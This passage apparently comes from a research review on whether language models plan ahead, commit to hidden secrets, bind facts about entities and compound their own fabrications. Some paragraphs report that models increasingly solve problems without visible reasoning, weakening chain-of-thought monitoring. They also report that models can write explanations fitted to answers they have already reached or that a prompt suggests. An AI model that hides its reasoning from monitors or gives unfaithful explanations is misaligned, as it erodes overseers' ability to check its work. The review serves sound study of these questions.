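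The regeneration test has a different weakness, which is that the topic of the first line can also favor a particular rhyme. A first line ending in "night" often leads to a second line about the moon or the stars, which makes "light" a likely ending even if the model never planned it. Comparing the result with other rhyme families does not remove this effect. Steering helps because it changes the target rhyme while leaving the first line unchanged. But, as in the question-answering experiments, the steering vector could also carry some subject matter. Maar and colleagues reduced this risk by using a mix of rhyme words for each family.

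The regeneration test can therefore detect slight preparation for the rhyme, while the context-swap test is more likely to detect preparation that greatly affects whether the model can rhyme. Both results would make sense if models usually prepare only the last few words. Maar and colleagues' examples fit this, since "sun and rain" and "bathed in a golden light" are short phrases at the end of the line.

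Hanna and Ameisen found some direct evidence for this kind of local planning. In a small minority of couplets, Qwen-3 14B activated a feature for a specific rhyme word before the word was due, such as a feature for "night" before it wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen also steered models by activating such features while the models continued 100 simple children's stories. The models often wrote the chosen word, and sometimes a whole phrase to accommodate it, such as "had a recurring dream". Larger models adapted the surrounding words more often, but few outputs were coherent and contained both the word and wording that prepared for it. The results also depended on the strength of the steering.

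The distance in the "rabbit" couplet was not much greater, since "like" comes only three words before "rabbit". The main difference is that Claude 3.5 Haiku has particular candidate words active at the line break, before it has written any of the second line. The injection experiments suggest that such a representation can shape a line from its first word, as in "Upon the meadow's verdant green", although the researchers chose that line's ending for the model.

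## Whether a model settles on content it has not stated

A language model asked to think of an object for a guessing game usually replies that it has thought of one, but in most experiments it seems not to have chosen anything at that point. Models sometimes write towards an answer they have not yet stated, mostly when the prompt suggests one or when they can work it out without writing down any steps.

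### The twenty-questions argument

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a model asked to think of an object never commits to one. It only makes each reply fit the earlier ones, so every object that fits all the replies so far remains possible.

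Shanahan and colleagues' test regenerates a reply. When the player gives up and asks for the object, the model names one. If the player regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits the earlier replies equally well. A person who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one both times. They don't report how often the model's answer changes.

Both versions of the last reply start from the same hidden states, so if those states had specified one object, the model should name it nearly every time. If the model always named an elephant, that would prove less, because an elephant might just be the most likely answer at the end of that conversation, even if the model had not used it to answer any earlier question.

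In a footnote, Shanahan and colleagues say the shortcoming could easily be fixed by having the model record the object, either in a monologue hidden from the user or in coded form in the visible conversation.

### Games with a secret number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, turned the argument into a measurement. They asked a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, followed this with a standard reply saying that it had done so, and then asked whether the number was, say, 3. Each trial contained only one such question, and they ran 200 trials for each number. If a model fixes its number before the question and answers honestly, its chances of saying yes must satisfy

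P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models tested, the sum was below 0.05, so they answered no to almost every guess. This may be only because any single guess is probably wrong. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085, but this was probably a coincidence, since its sum was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20.

Huang and colleagues also had two models answer up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with others, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o completed 13.5% of games without contradicting itself, and the smaller GPT-4o mini completed none. The researchers attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stored object, but the evidence is weak, because GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games when they told it its object at every step and gave it the correct rankings by properties such as size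 and weight.

Kocakir and Ugurdag (*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, 2026) used a game in which a computer can check every answer exactly. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but misplaced. In November 2026, the researchers played five games with ChatGPT's voice mode as the host, always guessing a number that fitted every answer so far.

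In each of five games, ChatGPT said it had picked a number but later contradicted itself, first between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but it then said that a guess of 73685 had only two correct digits. At the end, it named a number in four of the games, and each conflicted with at least four of its answers. In the other game, it said it had forgotten the number.

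Five games in one language on one account are too few to estimate a failure rate. Kocakir and Ugurdag also show that a flawless game would be weak evidence that the model had chosen a number. They simulated a host that has no number but answers each guess as if its number were picked at random from those still possible. This host never contradicts itself, and guessers needed 5.92 guesses on average to beat it, the same as against a host with a fixed number. A more capable model could therefore play perfectly without choosing a number.

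### Private reasoning between turns

Many newer models write out private reasoning before they reply, and they can record a secret there. Whether this helps depends on what happens to the reasoning after the reply.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* a limit for models that see only the public conversation. Suppose two words both fit the conversation so far, but the next question has a different correct answer for each. The model's reply probabilities depend only on the conversation, so they are the same whichever word is supposed to be the secret and cannot be right for both.

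The proof allows one exception. A model could choose its word by a fixed rule, so that the same opening always leads to the same word, and recompute the word at every turn. The model would then be truly committed to a word, but the word would be predictable.

To see what models actually do, Baldelli and colleagues stopped games of Hangman after four turns and copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, using five candidates that all fitted the letters so far. To pass, the model had to say yes to the word it had revealed and no to the other four, without having given the word away earlier. They ran the same test on a medical exercise in which the model plays a patient with an undisclosed illness. The table gives the percentage of 50 runs that passed:

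| Task and model | Reasoning discarded after each turn | All reasoning kept | Short private notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |
| Illness, GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 66% | 70% |
| Illness, GPT-OSS 120B | 26% | 54% | 96% |
| Illness, Qwen3 32B | 12% | 16% | 18% |
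| Illness, Qwen3 235B | 14% | 82% | 56% |

The notes column shows the paper's best method for Hangman, in which the model rewrites a private note at each turn. The notes were usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth the length of the full reasoning. Qwen3 32B did badly on the medical exercise in every condition, largely because it tended to tell the user the illness.

The low scores in the first column suggest that these models rarely use a fixed rule to recover the same secret. They can stick to one secret once it is written somewhere they can reread it. In Maar and colleagues' terms, this is explicit planning, even if the user never sees the text.

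Chat services have often discarded reasoning after each turn. Kocakir and Ugurdag note that newer Claude models keep it by default and that OpenAI lets developers keep it, but whether ChatGPT's voice mode keeps reasoning is undocumented.

Huang and colleagues also tested models within a single turn, and those that reasoned before answering did better. The test was based on a magic trick in which the user asks the model to think of four numbers, then gives instructions for duplicating the list, moving numbers around, setting one aside and removing others until one is left. If the model follows the steps correctly, the last number equals the one set aside. Models answering without written reasoning named two equal numbers in 0% to 26% of trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did so in all 150 trials and OpenAI's o3-mini in 97%, but two other OpenAI reasoning models did so in only 36% and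 50%.

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did much worse on the number-guessing test than on the trick, with sums of 0.64 and 0.205. This is probably because the trick asks for both numbers in the last reply, so the model can invent four numbers then and work through all the steps in its reasoning, whatever it claimed earlier. In the guessing test, the model cannot use a number it wrote down in a previous trial.

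### A word the model disowns

Hidden states can still affect whether a model treats a word as its own. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). In one example, he gave the model a sentence about a crooked painting and asked which word came to mind. He filled in "bread" as the model's answer, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model typically called the word an accident.

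Lindsey then repeated the conversation while adding a vector for "bread" to the hidden states before the answer. The model often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Vectors for unrelated words did not have this effect. The written text was the same each time, so the model apparently compares the word with something it represented before the word appeared.

That earlier representation may not be a settled choice. Hidden states just before an answer contain information about the likely next words, and "bread" is unlikely after a sentence about a painting. The model could deny intending "bread" because the word was unlikely, even if it had not selected another. As in other steering experiments, implanting a concept does not show what the model would have intended otherwise.

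### Explanations written towards an answer

Unlike the guessing games, some prompts suggest an answer, which can shape the model's whole explanation. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave an early demonstration. One of its methods was to arrange the answer options in a prompt's example questions so that (A) was always correct. Models then often chose (A) for a new question where it was wrong, and wrote an explanation that made it seem right.

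Maar and colleagues count this as implicit planning. They argue that the model must represent the answer before it writes the explanation, and that the explanation depends on that answer. Their argument is more convincing when the model has to infer the preferred answer from a pattern, as with option (A), than when the user states it and the model can read it from the prompt.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced one such explanation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the same work as the "rabbit" couplet. The user asked for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down to a whole number, and said they had got 4 by hand. The model cannot easily calculate this cosine. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied by 5 and got 4. The true cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians, or 0.92 if it is in degrees.

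In the circuit, the 0.8 depended on the user's 4 and on the upcoming multiplication by 5. The model had in effect divided 4 by 5 and presented the result as the cosine. This is a clear case of backward planning, because the model chose an earlier number to make a later step give the desired result. But the user had supplied that result, so the trace does not show the model choosing an answer of its own in advance.

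### How early an answer appears in a chain of reasoning

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for answers that nobody had suggested. They studied the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They trained small networks to use a single hidden state at each position to predict the final answer, the next few tokens and the total length of the reasoning. They used 12 sets of questions and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning.

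In the Parity task, a model must determine whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Both models went through the digits one by one. Until they had counted the last digit, the probe gave the right answer a probability of about 0.5, which is chance. The probability then jumped to 0.97 for the smaller model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B.

When the models had to answer Parity questions without written reasoning, they, like the probe, did little better than chance. The answer was probably missing from the early hidden states because the models had not computed it yet.

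On questions about general knowledge and common sense, however, the probe could often predict the answer within the first few tokens of reasoning, though less accurately than the model itself could answer with reasoning switched off. Xu and colleagues interpret this early signal as a rough impression of the answer, without a worked-out plan for reaching it. Their probes also could not reliably predict the length of the reasoning, except on tasks where it follows from the length of the question. This is a reason to be cautious about Dong and colleagues' success in predicting response length from the prompt.

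The early signal was still useful. Whenever the probe was very confident after five tokens, Xu and colleagues stopped the reasoning and had the model answer directly. Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, 12.4% of the general-knowledge questions and none of the Parity questions. Its average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points. So the written reasoning made almost no difference to the answer on some easy questions, but the model needed to write out the steps to solve Parity questions.

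### Solving problems without written steps

Models can now solve much harder problems without writing out steps. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out steps, solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

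*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that this ability improves as the base model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes to the architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with prediction. It also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its input through the same layers several times. Looping would allow more steps of calculation before each token than a single pass.

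A model can solve a problem silently without planning any text. It may do a great deal of hidden calculation to answer a maths question with a single number, but it has no words to prepare before that number. The "rabbit" couplet needed far less calculation, but its ending influenced the words before it.

Working out an answer silently and settling on an answer before explaining it both depend on hidden states that contain results the model has not written down. A model that can work out more answers silently will more often have its answer before it starts to explain, so it could write more of its explanations to fit a conclusion it has already reached. Xu and colleagues' results come from much less capable models, so they may understate how early the newest models reach an answer.

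In twenty questions, better silent reasoning might only help a model keep its replies consistent without choosing an object.

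## How facts already written constrain later sentences

A language model can write a consistent biography of someone who doesn't exist without planning any of it. Once a detail is in the text, later positions can attend to it, and words that fit it become more likely. This works in much the same way whether the detail came from the user, from training or from random sampling.

### An invented scientist

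Suppose a user asks for an example of a pioneering marine chemist, and the model invents one. It has written "Mara Keller was born in" and must now produce a place. The figures below are made up for illustration:

| Birthplace | Probability of sampling it | If sampled, probability that "her native" continues with that city or its country |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| Lisbon | 0.12 | 0.93 |
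| Toronto | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| About 30 other cities | 0.65 in total | Similar |

Before the program samples a birthplace, the chance that a later "her native" is followed by "Lisbon" or "Portugal" is about 0.12 × 0.93 + 0.88 × 0.01, or 0.12, if other birthplaces lead to those words 1% of the time. Sampling "Lisbon" raises the chance to 0.93, even though the phrase may come three paragraphs later.

The rest of Keller's life also changes to fit the city. In the Lisbon version, she might study salt levels in the Tagus estuary and publish her first paper in Portuguese. If the program samples "Vienna" instead, she might grow up far from the sea and first see it on a school trip. Either version could look planned, like the story about the fox.

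A chat model's choice of birthplace may be less open than in this example, and it might give most of its invented chemists the same one. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, sampled 50 answers to each of eight open prompts, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. For every prompt, the chat model's most common topic made up a larger share of its answers than the base model's did.

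G. and Lindsey argue that the chat model chooses a topic before writing its first word and stores this intention at the user's words. They let Llama-3.1-70B answer freely, then replaced the cached keys and values at the user's words with those from a prompt about a specific topic, such as haggis. With the right timing, the model wrongly reported in all eight cases that someone else had written the start of its answer. But those cached states also record what the user asked. After the replacement, they record a question about haggis, so an answer about pizza would seem out of place even if the model had never chosen pizza in advance.

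They also wrote the opening of the model's answer themselves, on a topic they chose. Over the next few hundred tokens, the chat model was less certain than when the same opening followed a prompt asking for that topic, while the base model was more certain. So if an experimenter replaces "Lisbon" with a city the model rarely picks, the new biography may be just as coherent, but the model may be slightly less confident in its wording.

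### Finding the right person's birthplace

Now suppose the biography adds a colleague, Tomas Lind, who was born in Oslo. To complete "Keller returned to her native", the model has to retrieve Lisbon, not Oslo. Entity binding is the link between a person or object and its attributes, and entity tracking is keeping up with changes to those attributes. Training cannot have stored Keller's birthplace in the weights, so the link must be in the hidden states.

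Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave an early account of how this works. In a typical prompt, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name each person's city. They proposed that the model adds a shared label, a "binding ID", to the hidden states of each pair:

- state at the person's name = f(person) + b(k)
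- state at the country's name = g(country) + c(k)

Here k is the number of the pair, and the vectors b(k) and c(k) don't depend on which person or country is in the pair. To answer a question about Alice, the model looks for the country with the same k.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over many prompts. They then exchanged the labels inside LLaMA-30B without changing any words:

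| Labels exchanged | Accuracy on the first person | Accuracy on the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Between the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Between the people | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of labels paired each person with the other person's country, and swapping both sets restored the original pairs. Random vectors had almost no effect.

Later work found that the label depends heavily on order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) located a part of the hidden state that mainly encodes whether a pair came first, second or third, and found that it plays a crucial role in binding. But Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that order alone cannot explain retrieval from longer lists. They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using up to 20 groups of items, and patched the hidden state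 at the end of one question into another. They designed the prompts so that each possible mechanism would lead to a different answer, and found three at work:

- The positional mechanism looks up a place in the order, such as "the second person described".
- The lexical mechanism uses the name in the question, such as "Keller", to find what goes with it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself.

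A question such as "Who was born in Lisbon?" requires the reflexive mechanism. "Keller" comes before "Lisbon" in the text, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "Keller" cannot contain her birthplace for the lexical mechanism to match.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula for the score of each candidate i:

score(i) = w₁ × N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ × [i = l] + w₃ × [i = r]

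N is a bell curve centred on the position p. Each bracket equals 1 if i is the candidate that its mechanism selects (l for lexical, r for reflexive), and 0 otherwise. The weight w₁ is constant, while w₂ depends on l, w₃ depends on r, and the width σ depends on p. This formula scored 0.95 at predicting the output probabilities of Gemma-2-2B after an intervention, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Using position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all candidates as equally likely.

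### Where retrieval fails

The bell curve is narrow at the beginning and end of a list and wide in the middle. The positional mechanism explained only about 20% of answers in the middle, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. A model writing about 20 chemists would therefore be most likely to confuse the ones it introduced in the middle, particularly with those next to them. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information nearly disappeared for every group in the first half of the list except the first.

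Distance also tends to make models choose the wrong candidate rather than give no answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that such mix-ups made up 65% to 100% of errors in a task with competing variables. At a distance of 1,024 tokens, the small model Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 questions right. Restating the correct fact every 128 tokens raised its score to 399. Repeated mentions of Lisbon in a biography may help in the same way, since each one puts the fact closer to the next sentence that needs it.

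Sometimes a model's hidden state contains the correct fact but its output is still wrong. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 older open models eight random pairs of words, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one pair. When the models answered wrongly, a linear probe found the right word about 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight. Steering towards the probe's answer raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points on eight models, but it also turned some correct answers into wrong ones.

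Models can confuse similar names even when they understand the task. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026), models that could send emails and edit calendars never chose the wrong tool, but they sometimes emailed the wrong person named Alex.

Facts that change are even harder to track. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used stories about putting objects into boxes, moving them and taking them out. Just before CodeLlama-13B named the contents of a box, probes could tell with almost 90% accuracy whether an object was in that box. When probes were used to find the locations of objects in general, accuracy was below 30%. The model apparently gathers the relevant sentences when a question requires them, rather than updating a full record of the boxes as it reads. If models treat people the same way, they don't keep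 a record of where a character lives and update it when she moves.

Tang and colleagues also found that the model handles removal with a crude shortcut. It marks the removed object as something not to mention, without recording which box it came from. This gives the right answer when each object exists only once, but it predicts particular mistakes:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
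| The story removes an object from a box that never held it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and one loses it | 56% | 27% |
| An object leaves one box and later enters another | 62% | 1% |

The percentages measure how often the model wrongly left the object out. Cancelling the mark inside the model brought the object back in about 60% to 75% of the failures in the first two situations. The larger model almost never made the last mistake, so this mistake may not affect current models.

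When a value changes many times, old values interfere with recall of the latest one. *Unable to Forget* (2025) introduced a test with up to 46 variables and 400 values, in which the model only has to report each variable's latest value. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared this interference with the opposite kind, in which later values disrupt recall of earlier ones. Earlier values interfered more in all 39 models tested, whereas people usually show the reverse pattern. More than 97% of the wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty. A model writing a biography in which Keller lives in ten cities could therefore confidently place her in one she has already left.

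### When the text contradicts training

The model learned nothing about Keller in training, so the text is its only source for her birthplace. If the text says that Marie Curie was born in Lisbon, "Lisbon" competes with the learned answer, "Warsaw".

Experiments on conflicts between a model's learned answer and the text in its prompt have produced very different figures, which *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tries to reconcile. In a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, models kept the learned answer 47% of the time when the prompt contained a passage with one name swapped for another. In a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, models followed the prompt 96% of the time when it contained a fluent passage supporting the false answer. *Three Regimes* attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. Quantity matters too, since models gave the learned answer less than 3.6%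 of the time when given 50 to 100 passages.

The effect of contradictory text also depends on the task. *Task Matters* (2025) found that contradictory text lowers performance on every kind of task that needs knowledge. If the task calls for learned knowledge, implausible text does less harm because models rely on what they learned instead. *Three Regimes* cites a result in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on such tasks fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a highly plausible contradiction.

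According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), some attention heads appeared to promote the answer already written in the text and others the answer learned in training, but later work found that these heads can switch roles when the conflict between the two answers changes slightly. Strengthening or weakening one head is therefore an unreliable way to control which answer the model gives.

A model can also write as though a false statement were true while probes of its hidden states still classify the statement as false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. Prompted models played their roles convincingly, but truth probes showed little change on false claims from the period, such as that light travels through an invisible aether.

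Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a much larger change. They gave Gemma 3 27B a scripted conversation in which the model appears to promote the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0%, and a probe for factual answers classified the false answers as factual. General science questions were mostly unaffected.

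The two studies used different models and placed the statements differently, so they don't directly contradict each other. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that adding context rotates the direction in which hidden states encode truth, so a probe trained without context may misread a long conversation. Lampinen and colleagues also could not test whether the representation they measured causes the model's answers.

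### Whether it matters who made the statement

Most experiments on conflicting facts put the false statement in a document or a user's message, but in the Keller biography the model wrote it itself. Chat models receive special tokens that mark who wrote each message, so in principle they could treat their own false statements differently from those they are given.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, presented the same text as a message from the model, the user or the system (the developer's instructions). In 13 of 25 open models, the hidden states distinguished the model's own message from the other two. Seven of these 13 models could also reliably identify which messages were theirs. When the researchers edited a few directions in the hidden states of six of the seven, the models labeled their own messages as not theirs, and sometimes labeled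 the user's as theirs.

The label for who wrote a message had no visible effect on simple retrieval. The edited models gave the last number in a message correctly at least 93% of the time, whichever writer the label named. This suggests that "born in Lisbon" would constrain a later sentence equally well if the user had written it, although retrieving a number from a short message is an easier test than using a fact from a biography.

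The wording of earlier text matters as well as its labels. G. and Lindsey found that each of five chat models predicted the next token more confidently when reading its own answers than when reading the other models' answers. The effect grew with model size and was absent at about 2 billion parameters. A model may therefore continue its own biography of Keller more confidently than one a user pasted in, even if both contain the same facts.

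But a model may abandon a claim even when the claim appears in its own earlier answer. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.3 70B model to play historical figures, then put false beliefs from the figures' periods into its answers. When the user replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," the model stood by the claim only 14% of the time. A more intensive form of character training raised this to 62%.

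How the text presents a claim can matter more than who wrote it. Lampinen and colleagues found that replaying conversations written by other models changed Gemma's hidden states about as much as a conversation Gemma had taken part in. A science fiction story in Gemma's own message had much less effect. When a script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the representation of the facts switched whenever the speaker changed. These results fit the view that the model adapts to whatever role the text gives it.

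### Signs that a fact was invented

Suppose a model writes that Keller was born in Lisbon, a detail it made up. Nothing in next-token prediction marks the birthplace as invented. The program samples "Lisbon" and feeds it back as the same token it would use in a true sentence about a real person. Training doesn't teach the model to treat its own output as less reliable either. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from earlier text in the training data instead of from its own output, and that data usually continues as if the earlier text were true.

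One might expect the draw to leave a trace, since "Lisbon" had a probability of only 0.12. G. and Lindsey did find that hidden states represent how surprising the latest token was, and steering along this direction changed how uncertain the model was about the next one. In their tests, the relative change in uncertainty was roughly

ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

where S is the surprise of the new token, H is the surprise the model should have expected on average, and a and β are constants. With natural logarithms, S for "Lisbon" is −ln 0.12, or about 2.1. If the 30 other cities in the example are equally likely, H is about 3.2. "Lisbon" is therefore less surprising than a typical draw, and this mechanism would not flag it. A guess among many reasonable options looks normal.

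A better sign of guessing is that the model recalled nothing about the person. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had two open models complete 12,293 factual sentences, including one about the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, an obscure name for which a model might write "Portland". They then blocked the end of the prompt from attending to the name. If this changed the output probabilities a lot, the answer depended on something the model associated with that person; otherwise, it was closer to a pure guess.

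In LLaMA-3-8B, detection methods separated the pure guesses from correct answers with AUROC scores of 0.86 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The scores were only 0.48 to 0.69 for false answers that came from a learned association, such as the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether the model is recalling something, not whether it is true. Keller's birthplace should therefore be easier to detect than a false detail about a famous chemist.

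Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, looked for such signs in long answers. They used another model with web search to label invented names, dates and citations, then trained probes to flag them as they appeared. On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe scored 0.87 and a version that also adjusted the model slightly scored 0.90, compared with 0.71 for the best method based on the model's uncertainty. The adjusted version caught only 72% of invented items while wrongly flagging 10% of the real ones. Some of the labels were also wrong.

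These probes worked almost as well when one model read text that another had written, so they probably don't detect a record of having made something up. A model reading about Mara Keller for the first time would also fail to recall her, and certain kinds of detail may look invented in any text.

Text that contradicts facts a model has learned can leave a different sign. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B and decoded its middle layers into words. Words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared more often than when the prompt contained no false fact. When the model went along with a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. When asked directly, it could also tell real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river. Keller's birthplace contradicts nothing the model has learned,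 so it might not produce the same sign.

The invented names in Obeso and colleagues' data show that the model can still write the detail even where a sign exists. Their scores combine all the labelled items in an answer, so we can't tell from them whether the sign is still there when the model reaches "her native". By then the model can correctly retrieve "Lisbon" from the earlier text, which looks the same whether or not Keller exists.

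## Fabricated facts that lead to further fabrications

A false claim in a language model's response can make further false claims in that response more likely, an effect researchers call snowballing. Some of this follows from consistency alone. If a model invents a birthplace for Mara Keller, the chemist in the earlier example, any later mention of her native city will also be invented. It is less clear whether one fabrication makes unrelated details less reliable. Accuracy usually falls over a long response, but this could also happen because the model has run out of reliable information about the subject.

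### Answering first and explaining afterwards

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions for ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. The questions asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities. Answering these takes several steps, but both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and explained their answer afterwards.

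When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether 9791 is prime, it said no, claiming that 9791 equals 13 × 751. But 9791 is prime, and 13 × 751 is 9763. In a new session, they asked whether 9791 is divisible by 13 and whether it is divisible by 751. GPT-4 said no both times, so it could reject the claim it had used as its explanation.

| | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers when answering first | 60% | 83% |
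| False explanations the model rejected when asked separately | 67% | 87% |
| Wrong answers when reasoning first | 9% | 4% |

The prime number results are the weakest part of this evidence. Every number in the set was prime, so a model with a habit of saying "No" would get the original question wrong and then appear to recognise its mistake in the follow-up, where "No" was always correct. This doesn't explain the results for senators and flights, where the wrong answer was "Yes" and the correction was "No". GPT-4 rejected 74% of its false claims about senators and 94% of those about flights.

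Zhang and colleagues also did not replace the model's first word to see whether the explanation would change with it. The false factorisation probably followed from the word "No", since a model that had worked out the factors should have been able to confirm them. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the written word from the effect of the hidden state that produced it.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question made the models reason before answering, which removed most of the errors. In 178 of the 199 remaining wrong answers, the models could still reject their own false claim. In one of them, ChatGPT claimed that three flights left a city that had only two, then based its route on the nonexistent flight. Mistakes in multi-step tasks can spread in the same way. Many current models reason before they reply, so the original problem is now mostly of historical interest.

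Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, tested how hidden states affect false answers in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model ran 20 times on each of 61 prompts, and 27 prompts produced both correct and false answers. Runs of the same prompt start from identical hidden states, so random sampling caused the difference. In nearly all cases, the output probabilities of correct and false runs clearly differed after one token. Akarlar then copied single hidden states between runs. Copying a state from a false run into a correct one made the answer false in up to 87.5% of trials, while copying in the other direction corrected the answer in at most 33.3%.

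Akarlar concludes that false answers are easy to fall into and hard to leave. However, only about 10% of ordinary runs on these prompts were correct, so any disturbance that made the model choose again would often have led to a false answer. The controls tested disturbances only in the false runs. Each figure also comes from 24 trials with eight prompts.

### Following claims through long answers

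A yes-or-no answer commits the model to defending one claim, whereas each sentence in a biography or an encyclopedia-style article can be right or wrong more or less independently. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured snowballing in such texts using 11 open models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3 families. The models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and ran without private reasoning.

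The prompts came from three collections:

- FActScore asks for biographies, and Chakrabarti used 64 of its subjects.
- LongFact++ covers 401 topics. Obeso and colleagues built it for their work on detecting invented names, with prompts about general topics, famous people, academic citations and court cases.
- WildHallucinations covers things that people had asked chatbots about. Chakrabarti used 48 of them, half without a Wikipedia page.

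For the first two collections, a Claude model split each response into separate factual claims, searched the web and labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. For WildHallucinations, the model checked the claims against a fixed set of web pages. Chakrabarti did not check these labels against human judgement. When Obeso and colleagues tested a similar method, its labels agreed with a human's on 84% of 50 items. In text with planted errors, the method found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Such mistakes may also occur one after another, since a search that finds nothing about an obscure person could make every true claim about that person look unsupported.

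Chakrabarti then compared what followed supported and unsupported claims in the LongFact++ responses of four Qwen3 models:

| Model size | Next claim unsupported, after a supported claim | Next claim unsupported, after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
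| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

Chakrabarti takes the rising ratio as evidence that snowballing gets stronger with model size. But a model that is often wrong anyway cannot have a high ratio. The smallest model was wrong 74% of the time even after a supported claim, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.35. The effect in percentage points hardly changes from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

Topic difficulty could produce the same pattern without any snowballing. A model that knows nothing about an obscure chemist will make one unsupported claim after another, while a model writing about Marie Curie will make few. To reduce this problem, Chakrabarti included only responses with at least one supported and one unsupported claim. The ratios were higher when all responses were included, from 1.28 to 2.85, so topic difficulty accounted for a substantial part of the effect.

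It probably accounts for some of the remainder too. A model may have learned much more about a politician's career than about her childhood, and neighbouring claims usually concern the same period. Several claims can also come from one sentence. If a model writes that Keller "studied under Tomas Lind in Oslo", the checker may count Lind and Oslo as separate unsupported claims, although the model fabricated them together.

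### Disagreement with a stronger model

To explain how one fabrication could lead to another, Chakrabarti compared each model's probabilities with those of a stronger one. For a possible next token x, the disagreement is

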